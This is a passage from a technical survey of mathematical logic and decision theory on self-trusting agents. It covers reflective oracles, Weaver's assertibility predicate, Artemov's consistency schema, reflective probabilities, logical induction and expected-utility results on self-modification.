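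*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than two actions and gave a corrected solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It also confirmed that, in any computable game with unknown rules, certain limit-computable strategies come arbitrarily close to being best responses to each other, with probability approaching 1.

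Wyeth and colleagues then applied the oracle to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own strategy and chooses its next action by predicting what it will do afterwards. The arguments that it learns to act well assume that its actual strategy is among those it considers possible, but Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of strategies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the strategies available with a reflective oracle form such a class, so the agent can give positive probability to a correct description of itself.

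*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a related oracle that directly supplies the predictions of a Bayesian reasoner. The universes this reasoner considers may contain agents that query the same oracle, including agents that use the reasoner's own predictions. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below.

All the players in these game-theoretic results must use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for independent players, but more plausible for an agent's model of itself or for members of a common culture. Reflective oracles can differ because they can assign different probabilities to machines that never halt. These probabilities can be set so that an oracle encodes any probability distribution over sequences, no matter how uncomputable. Some reflective oracles are therefore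 not limit-computable.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare this approach with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that learns by considering all computable environments. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include worlds that contain AIXI. The version with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, and a program can approximate its behaviour in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach to modelling agents as part of their environment. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they leave open how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent builds more capable successors that do the same.

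## 2013 to 2026: what computable approximations keep

No computer can run the agents with oracles, although a program can approximate some of their oracles in the limit. From 2013, several researchers tried to keep part of what an oracle or the omega-rule provides while staying closer to what a program can do. Some extended PA or changed what counts as proving its consistency. Others replaced proof with probability or expected utility.

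### The omega-rule inside a finite theory

A program cannot collect infinitely many proofs, but a theory can prove that they all exist. This suggests a finite version of the omega-rule, in which a theory T that has proved "for all n, T proves A(n)" may infer "for all n, A(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory is closed under this rule, a property that Weaver calls reflective coherence.

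No consistent enumerable theory T that contains PA is closed under the rule that infers "A(n) holds for every n" from a proof in T that every instance A(n) is provable in T. In Weaver's counterexample, A(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every instance is provable, because a true instance can be proved by calculation, and a false one would mean that T proves 0 = 1 and therefore everything else. The rule would then let T prove Con(T), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

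The argument uses enumerability only so that A(n) can be checked by calculation. It also works for PA(Πn), which is PA with all true Πn sentences as axioms, if we replace calculation with proof from those axioms. The statement "m codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA(Πn)" is Πn because it requires every extra axiom in the proof to be a true Πn sentence. Its negation is therefore Σn. PA(Πn) proves every true Σn sentence, and PA can prove that it does. So if the negation is true, PA(Πn) proves it, and if it is false, PA(Πn) is inconsistent and proves it anyway. PA(Πn) therefore proves that each instance is provable in PA(Πn), but an oracle for Πn questions does not enable it to prove the general statement, Con(PA(Πn)).

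Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly what separates proving that every instance of F is provable from proving that every instance is true. Suppose PA can put F(m) in both Σn+1 and Πn+1 form. Then PA proves "for all m, PA(Πn) proves F(m)" exactly when it proves "if PA(Πn) is consistent, then for all m, F(m)". For n = 0, a program can decide whether F(m) holds, and PA(Πn) is PA.

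Goodstein sequences provide an example that does not mention proofs. Replacing the base in each term with ω turns the term into an ordinal below ε₀. Increasing the base leaves this ordinal unchanged and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the sequence must eventually reach 0. For any one starting number, the argument needs transfinite induction only up to a fixed ordinal below ε₀, and Gentzen showed that PA can prove every such case of induction. PA can formalise Gentzen's argument, so, as Gadsby notes, it proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence starting from n reaches 0", but it does not prove that every sequence reaches 0.

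Adding uniform reflection for PA supplies the general statement. One use of the finite rule on top of PA has the same effect. Reflection justifies the rule for proofs in PA. Conversely, for any numbers k and m, PA proves "if k codes a PA proof of A(m), then A(m)". If k codes such a proof, PA proves A(m); if not, PA refutes the "if" part by calculation. PA also proves that every such conditional is provable in PA, so the rule gives "for all k and m, if k codes a PA proof of A(m), then A(m)", which is uniform reflection.

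The enlarged theory is T1 from the chain of successors. Its new axioms concern proofs in PA, not proofs in T1, so Weaver's argument applies to T1 as well.

Knowing that each instance is provable is also less useful than having the general statement. For example, there is a function F that grows slightly too fast for PA to prove that F(n) exists for every n. PA does prove that, for every n, it can prove that F(n) exists, but Gadsby shows that it does not prove the same about F(F(n)). T1 proves that F(n) exists for every n, and applying this result twice shows that F(F(n)) exists too.

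The difference also appears in omega-proofs generated by a program. PA proves a sentence exactly when it can verify that a specific program generates an omega-proof of the sentence of height below ε₀. Gadsby proves that PA can establish "for all n, PA proves A(n)" exactly when it can verify an omega-proof of "for all n, A(n)" of height at most ε₀. The finite rule therefore adds only one ordinal, ε₀ itself, to the heights allowed.

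### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver responded to the negative result by changing what an agent needs in order to act. He adds to an enumerable theory S a predicate "assertible", meant for sentences that someone would be fully justified in asserting. The axioms for this predicate include:

- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is assertible.
- "For all n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when every A(n) is.
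- If A and "if A, then B" are assertible, so is B.
- If A, then A is assertible.

A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The axioms do not include "if A is assertible, then A", which is the converse of the last item on the list.

The resulting theory, S+, proves by induction along a proof that all its theorems are assertible, since the axioms are assertible and the rules of inference preserve assertibility. By the argument above, S+ also proves that each instance of its own consistency is provable. Each instance is therefore assertible, and so is Con(S+).

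An agent may then act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. If an assistant that reasons in S+ reports that it has proved A, the agent can conclude that A is assertible and act without checking the proof. If the agent proves "for all n, A(n) is provable", it can conclude that "for all n, A(n)" is assertible. If it proves "A holds or A is provable", it can conclude that A is assertible. Weaver proved that if S is sound, S+ never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

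Löb's theorem does not prevent any of this, because S+ cannot infer A from the assertibility of A. As a result, the assertibility predicate is weak. Its axioms all hold if every sentence is assertible, so S+ cannot prove any sentence unassertible, not even 0 = 1. The guarantee that the agent's actions are safe comes from someone outside S+ who already accepts that S is sound. S+ must also omit the principle "A or not A" for sentences that contain the new predicate, because otherwise a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" would make 0 = 1 assertible.

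Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the agent must endorse all the successor's future decisions. Weaver's agents M1, M2, M3 and so on share a theory but have different criteria for acting. Agent Mi may act once it has proved that the action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κi times over. Twice over, for example, means "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". The axioms for these numbers are κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on. M2's criterion guarantees κ2 layers of assertibility, and M1's trust in M2's proof adds one more, which gives M1 the κ1 layers it needs to approve M2.

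No sequence of natural numbers decreases forever, so no natural numbers satisfy all these axioms. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and any finite set of them is true for some choice of natural numbers. Weaver describes the system as nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution.

### Consistency as a schema

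Sergei Artemov proposed in 2019 that PA can prove its own consistency if we do not require the result to be a single sentence. *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2020) replaces Con(PA) with a schema containing the sentence "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1" for each number n. PA proves each one by calculation, but seeing that all the calculations succeed takes an argument from outside PA. So Artemov also requires a selector, a program s for which PA proves "for every n, s(n) codes a PA proof of the nth sentence".

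*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains why the program must be explicit. If PA proves only that a suitable proof exists for every n, we have to assume that PA is Σ1-sound to conclude that those proofs exist.

Artemov's selector takes a PA derivation d and finds a level k such that every formula in d is Σk, so the partial truth predicate for that level applies to every line. The selector then writes a PA proof that each line of d satisfies this predicate, starting with the axioms and following the rules of inference. PA also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy the predicate, so 0 = 1 is not a line of d. PA can verify that this procedure works for every d.

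Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because k depends on d. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, uses a lemma of Gadsby's to show that if all the proofs a selector produces use axioms from one finite part of PA, then PA also proves the general statement. This holds because PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite parts. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove the general statement of its own consistency, so a selector for consistency must use more and more of the induction axioms as the derivations become more complex.

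Critics responded within weeks of the first version. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, read the proposal as replacing Con(PA) with a weaker schema, and thought logicians had long known about such things. Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objected that each level of complexity needs its own truth predicate, so Artemov had given a schema of proofs rather than a proof.

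Heck then objected more specifically, in a mailing-list exchange, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), that PA's proof that each instance of the schema is provable does not need truth predicates, because Weaver's two cases are enough. A trivial selector checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does, the selector derives the required sentence from the contradiction. This works for every enumerable theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, including inconsistent ones such as PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom.

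Artemov replied that this was not his proposal. He accepts that the trivial selector meets the formal definition but does not count it as a proof of consistency, because it would produce its output even if n coded a contradiction. In his view, a consistency proof is primarily an informal argument that no derivation contains 0 = 1. Formalising the argument in PA then confirms that it uses nothing beyond PA. He points out that logicians rely on a similar informal judgement when they reject Rosser's formula as an expression of consistency. Heck answered that Artemov's argument is simply an informal proof of the statement that each instance is provable.

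Artemov replies to the complaint that the schema is weaker than the general statement by arguing that Con(PA) is too strong. PA has non-standard models, which contain elements besides the ordinary numbers. Con(PA) fails only in models where one of these elements behaves like the code of a derivation of a contradiction, although it codes no actual derivation. He also notes that mathematicians accept PA's proof of complete induction, although no single sentence of PA expresses it for all formulas.

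The comparison with induction is imperfect, because a single sentence can express consistency. If its quantifier ranges over the ordinary numbers, as intended, Con(PA) means exactly that no PA derivation ends in 0 = 1. The formal part of the proposal also establishes very little by itself. By a result that Gadsby traces to Aleksandar Ignjatović, PA has a selector for the consistency of a theory U exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then U is consistent". This implication is a tautology when U is PA, but PA cannot prove it when U is PA + Con(PA), so no selector exists in that case, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019.

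Artemov's survey suggests that the proposal removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI. The proposal lets an agent certify derivations that it already has. For each n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A", and PA can verify that it does so for every n. But an agent could already use a proof that it had checked. To approve a successor, it needs a single sentence that covers proofs the successor has not yet found. The method does not even cover proofs that a statement is provable. Gadsby shows that PA has no selector for the sentences "if n codes a proof that 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

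### Probabilities that describe themselves

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove, but it allows an agent to be very confident in its own reasoning without being certain. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied probability assignments that describe themselves. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

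They add a symbol P to the language of a base theory that contains arithmetic, so that sentences can mention the probabilities of sentences. Let p(A) be the actual probability that an assignment gives to A. The assignment is coherent if logical truths have probability 1 and p(A) always equals p(A and B) + p(A and not B). The axioms of the base theory must also have probability 1. The reflection principle is then, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

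if a < p(A) < b, then p("a < P(A) < b") = 1

An assignment that satisfies this principle gives probability 1 to correct statements of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily to statements of their exact values. This lets it handle the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) < 1/2". If p(L) were below 1/2, the principle would give "P(L) < 1/2" probability 1, and therefore L as well. If p(L) were above 1/2, L would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so p(L) must be exactly 1/2. The assignment then gives probability 1 to P(L) being extremely close to 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to its being below 1/2.

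The existence proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof for reflective oracles. A coherent assignment q is a correction of a coherent assignment p if q gives probability 1 to "a < P(A) < b" whenever a < p(A) < b. A correction always exists, because we can interpret the symbol P as p and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true. A weighted average of two corrections of p is also a correction of p. Because the inequalities are strict, a < p(A) < b also holds for every assignment close enough to p, so a limit of corrections is a correction of the limit. The theorem therefore implies that some assignment is a correction of itself.

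*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, notes that the proof does not show how to compute the assignment. No program can compute any coherent assignment that gives the axioms of PA probability 1, whether or not it satisfies the reflection principle. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to any precision. We could then go through all sentences in order and choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of all choices so far positive. At least one option always works, and the program would eventually confirm one that does. The chosen sentences would form a complete, consistent extension of PA that a program can decide, which Rosser's theorem rules out.

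The assignment satisfies the reflection principle, but it cannot give probability 1 to both the general principle and the statement that P is coherent. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If p(G) were below 1, the reflection principle would make the assignment give probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to G. So p(G) is 1, and the assignment gives probability 1 to the false statement "P(G) < 1", though the error is smaller than any positive rational number. If the assignment also gave probability 1 to the reflection principle and the coherence of P, it would give probability 1 to "P(G) = 1", and therefore to the negation of G. This contradicts p(G) = 1.

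### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016) gave up exact coherence at any finite time to obtain a computable algorithm, the logical inductor. It updates its probabilities for mathematical sentences every day as it does more calculation. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

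Each day, a separate program adds theorems of a theory T, such as PA, to a growing list. The inductor sets prices for finitely many sentences, and traders buy or sell shares in them. A trader is a polynomial-time program whose trades vary continuously with the prices. We value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market.

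Suppose a fast program generates a series of sentences that T can prove, but whose proofs take a long time to find. If the prices stayed near 0.5, a trader could keep buying shares and gain about 50 cents on each one when the proof appeared. The criterion therefore forces the prices in such a series towards 1, even if the proofs always appear much later.

The algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their trades. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there are prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The trades must vary continuously with price, because a trader that bought below a certain price and sold above it could leave no price that meets this condition. A reflective oracle's answers are allowed to be random for the same reason.

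Several theorems describe what an inductor's prices say about the inductor itself. They apply to series of sentences that a fast program can generate, with errors that shrink to zero over time:

- If today's price for A is clearly between a and b, then today's price for "today's price for A is between a and b" is close to 1.
- If A is equivalent to "today's price for A is below 0.7", its price approaches 0.7.
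- Today's price for A is close to the price that the inductor expects A to have on a given later day.
- Given that the price of A will be above c on a given later day, the probability of A today is at least about c.

The last item, the self-trust theorem, resembles the reflection schema, with "the later price is above c" in place of "A is provable" and "A has probability of at least about c" in place of "A". The theorem applies to the inductor's own later prices, which reflect much more calculation, so the inductor does not have to trust a weaker system.

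However, the theorem does not give certainty, because the price of any sentence that T does not prove settles below 1. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if A is provable, then A" only if it proves A, so the price of this sentence also settles below 1 whenever T does not prove A. If T is sound, the price of Con(T) settles strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, the price on day n of "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. As with Artemov's schema, the inductor comes to accept larger and larger finite parts of the consistency statement without becoming certain of the whole.

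Every price converges, and the limits form a coherent assignment that gives T's axioms probability 1. No program can compute such an assignment, so no program can determine in every case when a price has come within, say, 0.01 of its limit. A price can stay near 0.9 for a million days and then fall. If a program could identify the right day, we could compute the limits by reading off the price on that day and repeating with smaller margins.

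An inductor and the complete theory C both emerge from revisions, with no signal to mark when the revisions end. C wrongly proves that some program halts, while an inductor is more cautious. If a program never halts but T cannot prove this, the inductor's price for "the program halts" settles strictly between 0 and 1.

These guarantees concern the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

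### Trust through expected utility

An agent also has to act on its probabilities. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself. They say one stage of an agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second.

They study updateless decision theory because agents that follow more common theories often do want to modify themselves. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being disposed to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so its earlier self would want to change it. An updateless agent evaluates each response using its original probabilities, so it pays and does not need changing.

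In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because some policy without it produces the same behaviour and is equally good. But the agent makes only one decision, so no stage of it has to trust another.

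The more informative result is about an agent that chooses one response at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, although green both times would be better. The theorem therefore needs an assumption that rules out such cases. The full list is:

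- **Limited self-modification.** A modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation, and that response is not itself a modification.
- **Fairness.** Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to, given that the agent would respond in the same way anyway.
- **Faith in its own calculation.** The agent expects a later response chosen by calculating the best combination of actions to be worth at least as much as that combination.
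- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best later response, considered alone, also belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of its procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.

Suppose a robot could rewire itself now so that it will turn left at a later junction. By fairness, this is worth as much as pretending to rewire itself and then turning left anyway. That is worth no more than the best combination of a non-modifying action now and a response later. By faith in its own calculation, the robot can do at least as well by leaving the later response to the calculation. By coordination, the calculation selects the same response as the robot's ordinary rule. Since the robot is certain it will follow that rule, it can do as well by choosing the best action now without rewiring itself. So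 it never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

Unlike an agent that must prove each action good, the robot does not need a weaker successor. It also does not need to predict what its later self will do, but it does need to know how good that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and they consider the assumption rather strong. The argument also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. The 2013 work on self-describing probabilities suggests a consistent way to handle these, but no program can compute those probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that logical induction could take their place if some conditions were added. A logical inductor's early beliefs are unreliable, which is a particular problem for an agent that always evaluates its responses from its original point of view.

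The conclusion, that the agent sees no advantage in changing itself, is also weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. An agent with badly mistaken probabilities could satisfy the assumptions and keep its mistakes.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned follow-up, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices. If the agent's trust in its own calculation falls short by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, its preference for modification is at most ε. The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions, the average advantage the agent sees in modification tends to zero.

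One set of conditions requires, roughly, that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another, and that one action is best regardless of the other response. A weaker set keeps the agent stable, but its policy may not be the best available. As a third option, the agent can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can test a modification by pretending to carry it out, so exploration does not require irreversible changes. The result does not cover a successor with its own separate probabilities, and a long-run average does not determine whether the agent will modify itself on a particular day.

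| Approach | Can a program run it? | What it establishes about itself | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA with uniform reflection for PA | Yes | That its PA part is sound, but not that the whole theory is | Needs another layer for its own proofs |
| Weaver's theory of assertibility | Yes | All its theorems are assertible | Cannot infer that an assertible sentence is true |
| Artemov's schema in PA | Yes | For each n, that n does not code a contradiction | No general statement, and no selector for PA + Con(PA) |
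| The complete theory C | Only by revising its answers | It is consistent | Proves that some program halts when it never does |
| Self-describing probabilities | No | Its own probabilities, to any finite precision | Cannot be certain of the general reflection principle |
| Logical induction | Yes, but very slowly | Its later prices are approximately trustworthy | Gives no signal that a price has settled |
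| Expected utility, as in Demski and colleagues | Not with the idealised probabilities it assumes | It sees no advantage in modifying itself | Must know the value of choices it cannot predict |
| Expected utility with learning, as in *Tiling Without Omniscience* | In principle, using logical induction | The advantage it sees in modification averages out to zero | Needs repeated decisions and gives no guarantee for any single one |
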